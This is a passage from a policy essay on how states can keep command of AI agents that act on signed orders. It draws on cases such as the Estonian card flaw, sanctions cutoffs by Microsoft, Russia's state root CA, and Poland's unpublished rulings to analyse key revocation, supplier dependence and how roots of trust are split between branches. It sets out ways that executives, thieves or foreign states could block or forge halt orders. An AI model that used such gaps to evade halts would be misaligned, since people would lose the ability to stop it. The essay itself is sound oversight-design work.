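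The government also chose who could update their cards first. From 3 to 5 November, it limited updates to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, including doctors and justice officials. These were sensible priorities, but in a constitutional dispute the same power would let an executive restore its own officials' keys days before the legislature's. A state whose AI obeys signed orders should set the sequence by law and include keys from every branch in the first group restored.

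Estonia had little time to plan. Valtna-Dvořák analysed 32 interviews with 41 experts who had worked on the problem, and found that officials improvised. They did not use the formal emergency procedures because nobody had cracked a card. It was also unclear which institution was responsible for electronic identity. The improvisation worked partly because the people involved knew each other well. That is less likely in a larger country, or when the branches of government distrust each other.

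### The lockout at the US Office of Personnel Management

Officials can lose their authority over a system even if nobody cancels their keys. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles human resources for the US federal government. In January 2025, days after Donald Trump took office, aides to Elon Musk who were running OPM locked career civil servants out of systems holding data on millions of federal employees, according to two unnamed officials (The Japan Times, 2025). Only some senior staff lost access, and only to some systems, according to Audacy's *Musk aides lock government staff out of computer systems*.

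Career employees kept their jobs, but they now found it difficult to know what the new team was examining or changing, according to the report as relayed by Musk Watch (2025). Stanley-Becker and Natanson (2025) reported in February, in *DOGE agents removed from sensitive OPM systems after security fears*, that some members of the new team had since lost access to two sensitive databases.

In March, OPB (2025) reported a wider restriction. Personnel officials across the government could no longer open their own agencies' records of new hires without approval from OPM's leadership. Veterans' hospitals had trouble hiring as a result.

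These cases concerned ordinary access permissions, not signing keys, and a new administration can legitimately decide who may use a government database. But an administrator could cut off a key holder's access in the same way. A judge with a valid key cannot stop an AI if orders can only be submitted through an account that the executive has closed. The verifier should therefore accept signed orders through several channels run by different administrators, including one that needs no account. Each branch should also keep its own copy of the log, so that people who lose access can still find out what the AI did afterwards.

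### A stolen key that nobody can cancel quickly

Every protection against wrongful suspension gives a real thief more time. On the web, a CA has 24 hours to revoke a certificate after obtaining evidence that someone has stolen the certificate's key. A "good" status reply can remain valid for up to ten days, so a thief who controls the verifier's connection could save one from just before the revocation and keep presenting it. The stolen key might then work for eleven days after the CA learned of the theft. In Estonia, people used cards with a known flaw for 65 days, though exploiting the flaw required an expensive attack on each card.

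Suppose the finance ministry's official can order payments of up to €2 million a day. A thief with the official's key could take about €22 million in eleven days, or €6 million during a 72-hour delay. If one office can cancel the key within minutes of an alarm, the thief can take at most €2 million after the alarm. Revoking the key may not end the ministry's liability. Blycha and colleagues point out that under common law, a principal who has presented an AI agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith before hearing that its authority has ended.

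The best compromise is probably to let any one branch partly suspend a key immediately. The suspended key could still sign stand-down orders, but the verifier would hold payments and other orders to act, without discarding them. The suspension would lapse after 72 hours unless a second branch confirmed it, and another suspension on the same grounds would need two branches from the start.

A thief's power to move money would then end within minutes. An executive acting in bad faith could stop the legislature from starting anything new for three days, but could not keep the drones in the air. Three days may still be too long during a coup, for example if the legislature needs the AI to unlock its own building. The designer should list such urgent orders in advance and allow them if the courts also sign.

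Officials need to practice applying these rules. Web CAs must have a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates at once and must test it every year. A state should run one drill in which officials cancel a stolen key at three in the morning, and another in which they restore a wrongly suspended key while the office that suspended it refuses to help.

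## Testing for dependence on foreign providers

A ministry could pass both of these drills and still lose command of its AI if a foreign government forced the ministry's suppliers to stop serving it. The ministry would still have its keys, but a signed order also has to reach the verifier, which may run on a cloud company's computers, rely on certificates from a private CA and pass approved orders to a model owned by a foreign firm. Each of these suppliers must obey the laws of at least one state, and often several.

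Sanctions are the most common way for this to happen. A state lists a person or organisation and forbids companies under its jurisdiction to do business with them. The state does not have to mention software or contact the supplier, because the supplier's lawyers may decide on their own that stopping is safer than risking a penalty.

### The International Criminal Court

On 6 February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, by executive order (JusticeInfo, *Life under sanctions*). In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts (Quell 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Irish Examiner's version of the report, *Trump sanctions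 on International Criminal Court prosecutor halt tribunal’s work*).

Microsoft confirmed "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Both statements can be true, since one account can be disconnected while others keep working, but they leave open who disconnected Khan. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the Court, not Microsoft, had made the decision, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in the evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It still maintained that it had not cut off the Court.

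Who closed the account matters less to a designer than it may seem, because an institution that fears losing a whole service has a strong reason to disconnect one member itself. If a prosecutor or judge could send orders to an AI only through such an account, sanctions on that one person would stop them from using a valid key in either case.

The Dutch government, which hosts the Court, could do little. In *Beantwoording vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk (CDA)*, ministers Veldkamp and van Marum (2025) told parliament that they disapproved of the sanctions but recognised American jurisdiction over American companies. They were also discouraging Dutch companies from going further than the sanctions required. When members of parliament asked whether any public body using American services could lose them at any moment without a judge being involved, the ministers replied that these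 sanctions were a specific measure for a specific situation, and that reducing such dependence would take years.

The Court decided to replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, from the German company ZenDiS. In October 2025, Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025) reported that the Court was about to sign the contracts. The Court confirmed the move, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. Germany owns ZenDiS outright, so the Court will now depend on a different state. This is probably safer, because Germany is a member of the Court and another company could take over the open-source software if ZenDiS withdrew.

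### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Sanctions helped to destroy Amsterdam Trade Bank, a solvent Dutch bank, in 2022. It had about 23,000 private account holders, and Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78% of it. The United States put Amsterdam Trade Bank on its sanctions list on 6 April (Wessels, 2023, *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*). The European Union never listed the bank itself.

Microsoft took the bank's systems offline eight days before the bankruptcy, which would have been 14 April, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* by the Dutch law firm VBK. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that staff lost their email, Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw the bank's cloud storage, and another supplier cut the bank's link to the European payment system. An attempt to sell the bank failed on the evening of 21 April, and a court declared it bankrupt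 the next day.

The loss of its computer systems was only one cause of the bank's bankruptcy. Other banks had blocked its accounts, and its assets had fallen from €1.4 billion to €953 million since the start of the war, partly because customers withdrew their money. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Situatie in de Oekraïne* (2022), the finance minister told parliament that the bankruptcy was a direct result of sanctions.

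Microsoft may also have acted sooner than it had to. According to Computable, the bankruptcy trustees argued that it could have continued its service for a month after 6 April. They still needed the bank's records, so they set up a separate foundation to receive them. Amazon agreed to release 44 terabytes of data. Microsoft refused, calling the foundation an obvious attempt to evade sanctions, and told the trustees to seek an exemption from the authorities. The trustees' lawyer expected that to take at least six months.

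On 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to give the trustees access within 48 hours, with penalties of €10 million a day, up to €100 million. The judge found it implausible that complying would expose Microsoft to significant legal risk. Two days later the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued *General License No. 32* (2022), which allowed, until 12 July, the dealings needed to wind down the bank.

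The judgment came 19 days after Microsoft cut off the bank and 11 days after the bankruptcy. It recovered the records but came too late to save the business. A ministry whose provider stops hosting its AI agent could face the same delay, even with a strong legal case and a sympathetic court.

### Nayara Energy

In July 2025 the American company Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, because of European sanctions. Nayara runs about 8% of India's refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of the company. The EU listed Nayara in a sanctions package it adopted on 18 July. The suspension began on Monday 28 July and ended at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, according to PTI's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025). Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that staff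 could not reach their email or company data during the suspension, and that Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff.

Nayara bought these services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary and argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) explains why Microsoft might have stopped anyway. An EU listing bars European persons, including a foreign company's European subsidiaries, from making "economic resources" available to the listed firm, and European Commission guidance says these can include services. Microsoft's support staff and operations span borders, so suspending all services was the easiest way to avoid a violation. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off or reconnect it.

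Microsoft was in talks with the EU when it restored the services, just before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. Nayara said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition. No judge therefore ruled on whether European sanctions justified the suspension.

Christakis describes two earlier cases that did not involve Microsoft. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would shut off its software throughout Venezuela to comply with an American executive order, then obtained a licence and restored service within weeks. In November 2018 SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks under American pressure, a decision the EU publicly regretted. A supplier's home government may therefore be unable to prevent a cut-off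 it opposes.

| Customer | What stopped | Law behind it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's prosecutor, 2025 | One official's email | US sanctions | He moved to another provider |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Email, files, payment link | US and UK sanctions | Bankrupt within 8 days |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Email, messaging, company data | EU sanctions | About 2 days |
| Adobe's customers in Venezuela, 2019 | Design and document software | US executive order | Weeks |

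These suspensions remain rare, and Christakis warns against treating them as routine. But none of the customers in the table had lost a password or a signing key.

### Losing access to an AI model

A supplier can also withdraw an AI service for its own reasons. On 25 September 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) told Microsoft's employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that Microsoft's review had found the unit was using the company's AI and cloud products to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. No foreign government had ordered the cut-off. Many people would support the decision, but a ministry has to plan for the same power being held by a supplier whose reasons it does not share, as the Pentagon did with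 Anthropic.

A provider can cut off a customer because of its ownership as well as its conduct. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not support, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A contractor that runs a ministry's agent could therefore lose access to the model if such a firm bought a majority stake in it.

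To prepare for such a loss, the ministry can keep a second model's weights on its own machines. No supplier can then switch that model off remotely, as long as the software that runs it does not check a licence over the internet. The backup may be less capable and will become outdated, so the ministry should decide in advance which tasks the backup can safely do.

Cloud companies have tried to reassure their European customers. Fortune reported that Microsoft promised to contest orders to halt its European operations and, if it was losing, to let European partners use code stored in Switzerland. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts, and that its Azure Local product could run some workloads for a period while disconnected. Amazon designed its European cloud, which has its own staff and certificate authority, to keep running if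 it lost its connection to the rest of the world.

The product that runs while disconnected is more useful than the promise to go to court, because a customer can test it before a crisis. Amsterdam Trade Bank failed long before any lawsuit could have ended. The customer should also ask who signs the disconnected system's updates, since a copy that cannot receive them becomes less safe over time.

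### Russia's state root

*Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* (Böck, 2022) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign CAs including DigiCert and Sectigo revoked the certificates of some Russian organisations or refused to issue new ones. TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions* explains that other CAs could not renew certificates because sanctions stopped them from accepting payment. Browsers show a warning when a website has no valid certificate, even if its owner still holds the private key.

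The Russian government created its own root, the Russian Trusted Root CA. According to records posted in a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, its subordinate CA dates from 2 March, six days after the invasion, and issued a certificate to the state-controlled bank VTB on 4 March. Other records posted there showed that the CA Thawte had revoked certificates belonging to VTB, another bank and Russia's central bank.

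Russians could install the root themselves or use a domestic browser that already accepted it. Either choice kept the affected websites working but also let the state intercept traffic to other websites, as Kazakhstan had tried to do. The digital rights group EFF noted that the root was valid for ten years, far longer than necessary for a stopgap.

Two proposals would have reduced this risk. The maker of the Yandex browser said it would accept the root only for websites on a published list and planned to run a public log of the certificates. In the mailing-list thread *Russia preparing for MitM*, MCC CS (2022) suggested that Mozilla build the root into Firefox but accept it only for addresses ending in .ru. This would have protected Russians' use of foreign websites, but not of Russian ones. Another participant replied that the root failed the technical requirements for inclusion.

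The emergency root has since spread into other software. *Beyond OS Trust Stores* (Tolley, Morse and Crandall, 2026) examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store promoted after the sanctions, and found the state's certificates inside apps, concentrated in the most downloaded ones. An app can trust a certificate it carries even if the phone's owner never installed it. The study looked at the apps' files, so it could not establish whether each app uses the certificate when it connects. However, earlier tests by another researcher found that several popular apps did accept certificates from the state root.

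A ministry that loses its foreign CA would face the same pressure to add a new trust anchor within days. It should prepare the anchor beforehand, limit it to named offices and have it expire after perhaps 30 days unless the trust list's members renew it. It should also search every program that checks certificates for copies of the anchor, because deleting it from the main list would not remove them.

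### ICANN's refusal to cut off Russia

At the end of February 2022, Ukraine also asked ICANN, which runs the internet's naming system, to withdraw Russia's top-level domains, such as .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia. It asked RIPE, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw Russian addresses. Both refused. ICANN's chief executive replied on 2 March that its mission did not include imposing sanctions and that it had to stay neutral.

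Removing .ru would have disrupted independent media and anyone who used a .ru address to oppose the war, as well as Russian government websites. It would also have given other governments a reason to build their own root. By leaving .ru in place, ICANN probably preserved more trust in its root than it would have by making a justified exception.

ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request is weaker evidence of how it would respond to an order. Ukraine had no jurisdiction over ICANN and could only ask, whereas the CAs that withdrew from Russia had to obey sanctions law. An American court order would be much harder for ICANN to refuse. A ministry can therefore take a root operator's neutrality as a reason to expect good behaviour, but should still plan for the operator being forced to comply with an order.

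### A disconnection drill

The ministry can measure its dependence by cutting itself off on purpose, in a copy of the system that cannot move real money.

1. **List every supplier and the states whose law could stop it.** Write L_i for the set of states that could stop supplier i, through its place of registration, its parent company, its staff or its machines. Microsoft's service to Nayara had L = {India, United States, European Union}, although the contract was with an Indian company. For certificates, *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) offers a method that software can follow: collect each certificate's chain up to the root, then record the issuer, its country and the expiry date. The country field does not name the issuer's owner, so it would have listed DigiNotar as Dutch and missed its American parent.

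2. **Add people to the list.** Amsterdam Trade Bank's British employees had to resign on 23 April 2022, when a British licence expired. The Court's American staff heard that they risked arrest if they travelled home. If three of the five root key holders are citizens of one foreign state, that state's sanctions could leave a 3-of-5 key unable to sign.

3. **For each state s, disconnect every supplier with s in L_i at the same time.** Sanctions can remove mail, storage and payments together, and a drill that removes one supplier at a time may let each of them serve as the other's backup. Blocking the network is not enough. The testers should also close accounts, revoke certificates and cancel licences, since a supplier can do all of these while the connection still works.

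4. **Submit the same set of orders at intervals, and record which ones verify and which ones the AI carries out.** Include a payment, a stand-down order, a new official's certificate and a software update. Include invalid orders too, because a disconnected verifier may accept something it should refuse.

5. **Continue until everything the system has stored in advance has expired.** In the copy, the testers can move the clock forward instead of waiting.

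Suppose the ministry's officials use seven-day certificates from an American-owned CA, and its verifier refuses payments when the revocation list is more than twelve hours old. The model runs on an American cloud, and staff need 30 hours to start the backup. An American cut-off might then produce these results.

| Order | After 1 hour | After 2 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payment | Verifies, but no model carries it out | Refused, revocation list too old | Refused, certificate expired |
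| Stand-down order | Accepted | Accepted | Refused, certificate expired |
| Payment signed with a key stolen since the cut-off | Verifies, but no model carries it out | Refused, revocation list too old | Refused, certificate expired |

A one-hour drill would have revealed only the missing model. If the ministry had responded by starting its backup model within minutes, the thief's payment would have gone through, because no notice of the theft could reach the verifier. The ministry needs a second source of certificates and revocation lists before it makes the model faster to replace.

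The maximum time to recover should depend on how long the public can wait. It might be an hour for a stand-down order and three days for pensions; eight days was too long for Amsterdam Trade Bank. The time is measured from when the supplier stops providing the service, even if nobody notices until later. A recovery counts only if it needs no help from the supplier, a court or a sanctions office.

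Drills that disconnect one supplier at a time can also give a misleading total. If restoring supplier i's function takes time t_i, then n separate teams can finish in:

T = max(t₁, …, t_n)

but a single team needs:

T = t₁ + … + t_n

If five functions take six hours each to restore, the ministry recovers in six hours when staff work on all five at once and in thirty when they restore them one after another. Without enough trained people to work in parallel, it would meet a 24-hour limit in every separate drill but miss it in a real cut-off.

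### What domestic hosting costs

After a failed drill, most ministries could keep using foreign suppliers every day, provided they became able to work without them for a few months. Complete independence is expensive, and Christakis argues that it still leaves foreign links through updates, certificates and supply chains, and slows the delivery of security fixes. The Dutch ministers called full digital autonomy for Europe impossible, undesirable and unnecessary.

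Domestic hosting also strengthens the home government. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* argues that foreign companies' withdrawal from Russia helped the state to control the internet there. The Russian government had already sought this control, passing a "sovereign internet" law in 2019 and testing disconnection from the global network in 2021. The missing certificates gave the government a practical reason for control that ordinary users could accept. An executive that wanted to control a parliament's AI could likewise cite a real foreign threat to justify moving the system to a state data centre.

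Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance that the home executive unlawfully shuts down a domestic host, and a 1% chance that a foreign government stops a host abroad. If the ministry keeps one host in each place and either can run the system alone, both must fail before orders stop. With independent risks, the chance is:

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02%

But if each host could alter the verifier, the chance that one of them could forge orders would rise to about 3%. The second host is therefore worth having only if the hardware at both sites blocks altered software. The two hosts must also share a record of completed orders, or the bank could pay the same order twice.

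The risks are also partly linked. After a coup, foreign governments often impose sanctions on the new rulers, and cautious suppliers may then stop serving the whole state. A parliament that had kept a host abroad in case of a coup could lose it in the same week as its domestic host. In peacetime, the ministry should ask the foreign government for a standing licence that names the parliament and the courts as permitted customers, and have the supplier confirm in writing that it would rely on that licence.

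A host abroad also cannot help with actions that take place entirely within the country. The executive could order the central bank to ignore its instructions, or tell internet providers to block the connection. For payments, a second domestic host offers better protection if the executive cannot appoint or dismiss its managers. The foreign host is most useful for keeping the log, spare certificates and a copy of the verifier where the executive cannot destroy them.

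## Dividing keys between branches of government

Even if every supplier is domestic, some part of the state has to run the root of trust. Courts and legislatures sometimes need to stop what an executive agency is doing. If the agency's AI obeys only signed orders, its verifier must be able to recognise court and legislative signatures. In the United States and Brazil, the executive runs the root that government bodies share.

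### The US Federal Public Key Infrastructure

US agencies use the Federal Public Key Infrastructure, a network of CAs, for staff identity cards, signatures and encrypted email. The General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency that serves the others, describes the network in *Federal Public Key Infrastructure 101*. Executive agencies share one root, COMMON, with dozens of CAs connected to it. A second CA, the Federal Bridge, connects organisations with their own roots. It signs a cross-certificate for each organisation's root, so that a verifier that trusts COMMON can also check that organisation's signatures.

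A programme office, the Management Authority, runs both COMMON and the bridge. The Policy Authority, which GSA co-chairs, writes the rules and oversees the issuing and revoking of cross-certificates. Agencies' chief information officers appoint its members. It acts under a council of those officers, so its power comes from the executive branch.

The Senate has its own CA, under its Sergeant at Arms. According to GSA's *FPKI Ecosystem Changes*, updated in August 2026, WidePoint, a commercial vendor, signs that CA's certificate. A verifier that trusts only COMMON therefore follows this chain:

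COMMON → Federal Bridge → WidePoint's root → Senate CA → Senate official

The same list of active card issuers includes no CA for the House of Representatives or the federal courts. They may buy certificates from a commercial CA on the list or sign in some other way, but an agency that wanted its AI to recognise judges' signatures would have to find out how judges sign.

The executive could break the Senate's chain by revoking either the bridge's certificate or WidePoint's. *Federal Bridge CA G5 Migration* describes GSA's plan to revoke both in 2026 as part of a routine move to a longer key for the bridge. COMMON's operators would certify a new bridge in August, the new bridge would certify eleven outside CAs, including WidePoint's, and the old certificates would stop being valid by the end of November. If the operators left WidePoint out of such a migration, verifiers that relied on COMMON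 would reject every Senate signature. They would also reject signatures from WidePoint's other customers, so people would notice quickly.

An agency can avoid this dependence by storing the Senate CA's key in its verifier as a separate trust anchor. This takes little extra work because agencies already have to install COMMON, which Windows, Apple's systems and Firefox do not include by default. The agency's own administrators could still delete the Senate's anchor.

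### What the Government Publishing Office signs

The Government Publishing Office (GPO) belongs to the legislative branch, but its website carries official documents from all three branches, according to GPO's *GovInfo Earns New Certification for Digital Trustworthiness*. GPO's policy is to put the digital signature of its Superintendent of Documents on the PDF files it publishes. In a presentation, GPO (2009) traced that signature to GeoTrust, a commercial CA, and then to a root belonging to the software company Adobe, so readers could check it without relying on COMMON.

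GPO also ran a CA that connected to the Federal Bridge by 2006. GPO's *Circular Letter No. 634* (2006) announced that, starting that December, the CA would offer executive agencies certificates for sending documents to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Executive agencies could then depend on a legislative body's CA for this task.

GPO's connection to the bridge appears to have ended. GSA's *Federal PKI Activity Report* (2023) listed GPO's cross-certificate for removal, with an expiry date of 25 June 2023. GPO was not among the eleven CAs due to receive new certificates in 2026 and is missing from the current audit schedule in GSA's *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*. GSA's introductory guide still lists GPO, under its old name, so a designer should check such guides against the certificates in force.

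A signature from the Government Publishing Office (GPO) shows only that nobody has altered a document since GPO released it, which is not enough to authenticate a court order. An AI that stopped whenever it received a court opinion with this signature would be relying on GPO's staff to report what the court had decided, and on its own reading of the opinion. An order to halt an AI should carry the judge's own signature and name the system it applies to.

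### Brazil's national root and the judiciary's CA

Brazil chose a single national root for its certificate system, ICP-Brasil, which began with a presidential decree in August 2001. The federal National Institute of Information Technology (ITI) runs the root. In 2018, ITI told Congress that it was linked to the Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff office. ITI's *Carta de Serviço ao Usuário* (2025) links the institute to the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services.

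The president appoints the members of the steering committee that sets ICP-Brasil's rules, according to Bugzilla's *Bug 1674669*, a request for Mozilla to accept the Brazilian root. The members include representatives of civil society and researchers. On a 2022 chart from ITI, all the seats marked for government belonged to executive offices.

The judiciary has its own CA beneath this root, AC-JUS, which operates under its *Declaração de Práticas de Certificação* (2023). The Presidency also had its own CA in 2019. Because AC-JUS holds its own signing key, an executive official cannot use that key to certify a false judge or to quietly revoke a single judge's certificate after an unwelcome ruling.

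But whoever controls the national root can revoke AC-JUS's certificate or refuse to renew it, and every signature that depends on AC-JUS would then fail. They could also create another CA and have it certify an impostor as a judge. ITI audits the other participants, so it could say it removed AC-JUS for failing an audit. Nobody appears to have accused ITI of using these powers against the courts.

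A Brazilian agency could protect its AI from both dangers. If the verifier accepts a judge's certificate only when the chain passes through AC-JUS, it will reject a false judge's certificate issued by another CA. If it also stores AC-JUS's key as a trust anchor, it can continue to accept judges' signatures even if ITI revokes AC-JUS.

### Poland's unpublished rulings

In Poland, the executive controls the last step before a Constitutional Tribunal ruling takes effect, which is publication in the official gazette, the Journal of Laws. *Consequences of the Lack of Promulgation of the Judgement* (Mijal, 2026) explains that the constitution requires the tribunal's rulings to be published immediately. The prime minister publishes the journal, with help from an office that answers to the prime minister. Governments of opposing parties have refused to publish rulings.

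Both refusals grew out of a 2015 dispute. Szczerbiak (2026) recounts in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* that an outgoing parliament led by the liberal Civic Platform chose five Tribunal judges. The incoming majority, from the right-wing Law and Justice party, rejected them and chose five others. The Tribunal held that three of the original choices were lawful, but the new government kept its own nominees, whom critics call "understudy judges".

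In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law on its own operation. The Law and Justice prime minister refused to publish the ruling, arguing that the panel had too few judges. In 2024 a government under Donald Tusk, whose party had chosen the rejected judges, also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. Its resolution of 18 December 2024 said that rulings made with understudy judges are legally defective and are not universally binding. That reason covered only some rulings, but a Warsaw appeal court found that the prime minister had published no Tribunal judgments since March 2024.

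Tusk's government had the better argument about the judges. As I-CONnect's *Social Rights at Stake* notes, the European Court of Human Rights has held that panels with these judges are not lawfully established tribunals. But that does not give a prime minister the power to choose which rulings count. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, criticised both refusals. In 2024 it said the government should publish the judgments despite doubts about the Tribunal's members, and let courts assess their legal effect.

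The effect of an unpublished ruling depended on who applied it. In June 2024 the Tribunal ruled for people who had retired early. According to the Commissioner for Human Rights' *The case of the non-publication of the Constitutional Tribunal's judgment*, between 150,000 and 200,000 pensioners could benefit, but the state pension agency considers the ruling to have no force until it is published. Mijal reports that courts in Świdnica and Włocławek took the same view. A court in Szczecin ordered the agency to recalculate a pension anyway, and an appeal court upheld the order.

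The Constitutional Tribunal held in *The Prime Minister's exclusive power to issue the Journal of Laws* (2025) that a ruling's legal effect cannot depend on publication. Two of the five judges dissented, one of the disputed judges presided, and the government did not publish this ruling either. On 18 November 2026 three chambers of the Supreme Court agreed that the Tribunal's rulings are valid without publication, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). But the European Court of Human Rights had found in 2021 that judges in one of those chambers did not form a lawful tribunal.

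PCH24.pl's *„To początek nowej ery”. Donald Tusk ogłasza pierwszą publikację uchwały TK* (2026) reports that Tusk announced the first publication in years eight days before the Supreme Court's decision. It was a resolution by the Tribunal's judges on their rules of procedure, which the conservative outlet called illegal. Control over what is published also lets a prime minister choose which version of a divided court to recognise.

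If an AI needs an executive countersignature before it accepts a court's order, the executive can block that order in the same way. The AI would probably be stricter than the Polish system, where some pensioners won because individual judges were willing to apply an unpublished ruling. A verifier that required the countersignature would have refused all of them.

### Three ways to arrange the roots

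Suppose a tax agency runs an AI agent that freezes suspects' bank accounts. A court finds the freezes unlawful and signs an order for the agent to stop. The agency disagrees and signs an order for the agent to continue. If the agency cannot alter the verifier, whether the agent stops depends on how the state has arranged its roots of trust.

When the executive holds the only root key and a judge signs an order to halt an AI agent, the verifier follows the chain of certificates from the executive's root to the court's certificate authority, and then to the judge. If the chain is intact and the verifier gives halt orders priority, the agent stops. But the executive can revoke the court's certificate before the ruling, or decline to renew it. It can also wait until after the ruling and certify an ally as a judge, who then lifts the halt. Deadlock is unlikely, because the executive can always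 end the dispute in its own favour.

**Separate roots for each branch.** The verifier stores three anchors and accepts each one only for that branch's orders. The executive cannot revoke the court's certificate, so both the halt and the order to continue are valid, and the verifier needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest is to let the agent do only what every branch permits:

A = A_E ∩ A_L ∩ A_J

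Here A_E, A_L and A_J are the sets of actions that the executive, legislature and judiciary allow. The court's order removes freezing from A_J, so the agency's order to continue has no effect.

The drawback of dividing the keys is that any branch can stop the agent alone, and a captured court could keep it stopped indefinitely. Courts can also contradict one another, so the verifier needs rules for which court can overrule which.

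Separate roots also give power to whoever runs the court's root. In July 2026, two people whom the Polish parliament had elected to the Tribunal in March could not enter its building for a judges' meeting, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Awantura o Trybunał. Donald Tusk zapowiada wykorzystanie „wszystkich dostępnych środków”* (2026). The manager of a court's root could similarly exclude new judges by not issuing their certificates.

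The three branches could share a root key, with any two able to certify or revoke a branch's certificate authority (CA). The judge could still sign the halt alone, and the executive could not revoke the court's CA without another branch's support. The two-branch rule should not apply to the halt, because the court would then need the legislature's support, which it is least likely to get when the legislature backs the executive.

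Requiring two of three signatures is weak protection when one party controls both the government and parliament. In March 2024, nine months before the Polish government's own resolution, the lower house of parliament declared that authorities might break the law by relying on the Tribunal's defective decisions. Law and Justice, which governed in 2016, also had a parliamentary majority. Either government could probably have obtained parliament's signature and revoked the Tribunal's certificate.

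Requiring all three signatures for revocation would prevent this, but a captured court could then refuse to sign and keep its certificate. The same threshold for renewal would let the executive block the court by doing nothing. Each change therefore needs its own rule:

- The court can renew its own existing certificate alone. If it needed another branch's signature, an allied executive and legislature could let the certificate expire.
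- A new court key needs the court's signature and one other branch's. Otherwise the executive and legislature could install a court of their own.
- Only all three branches together can revoke the court's certificate, although the court can suspend its own key if someone steals it.

The court needs a backup key in separate storage, because losing its only key would leave it unable to approve a replacement.

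| Arrangement | Who can stop the court's halt from working | Main risk of deadlock or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One executive root | The executive, or whoever runs the court's CA | Little deadlock, but the executive wins every conflict |
| Separate roots | Whoever runs the court's root | One branch can stop the agent indefinitely |
| Shared root, any two branches | Any two branches, or whoever runs the court's CA | An allied executive and legislature can remove the court |
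| Shared root, with a rule for each change | Whoever runs the court's CA, or all three branches | A captured court can refuse to give up its certificate |

For an agent that can seriously harm people, it is probably best for the verifier to store the court's key as a separate anchor, valid only for halts, and to use the shared root for all other orders. A captured court could then stop the agent but could not give it any other order. Removing the court's anchor should require the court's signature. Otherwise the agency, which cannot revoke the court's key, could remove it with a software update.

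A halt should also expire after perhaps 30 days unless a larger panel of judges renews it. This limits the damage one corrupt or mistaken judge can do and gives the agency time to appeal.

None of these arrangements can settle who is lawfully a judge, which was the original dispute in Poland. The state can reduce the danger by dividing the court's root key among judges from several courts who took office under different governments and requiring most of them to sign. A new government would then have to replace judges in several courts before it could control the key.

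## Keeping custody of seals and signing devices

Dividing a court's root key among several judges protects the court only while those judges have the devices that hold their shares. A dismissed official may refuse to return a device, and the verifier will accept that device's signatures until somebody revokes the key. Official seals have caused the same problem for centuries, and Chinese companies still depend on them.

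### The legal force of a company chop

A company chop is a stamp that carries the company's full registered name in Chinese. China Briefing's *Company Chops in China* says that companies need one to do business and must file it with the police, and that the manager who keeps it is only its temporary custodian. But Caixin's *Former 'Amazon of China' Finds New Role at Center of B-List Divorce* (2020) explains that whoever controls the chop can officially approve any company document. Many official transactions, such as changing the company's registration, cannot go ahead without the chop, so its holder can also block them.

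Chinese courts generally presume that a company agreed to a contract bearing its genuine chop, or seal. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *China contract boot camp* (2019) quotes a case in which the Supreme People's Court called the seal "merely preliminary evidence" of an agreement, but rebutting that evidence is hard. In one of the firm's examples, a foreign-owned financial company received a demand for a large commission, based on a letter that bore its chop but that its senior managers had never seen. The trial court upheld essentially the whole claim. The company settled on appeal, after producing evidence that the letter was illogical and out of character.

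The court has since given more weight to whether the person who used the seal had authority. Under its 2023 interpretation of contract law, described in CMS's *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part*, a party relying on a contract that has a seal but no signature must prove that someone with authority concluded it. A company also cannot escape a contract by showing that the seal was forged if an authorised person made the contract. But outsiders who reasonably believed that the person had authority can hold the company to the contract even if they did not. CBL Translations' *China Law Library* adds that a company may owe damages if a thief uses its stolen seal to defraud someone who did not know of the theft.

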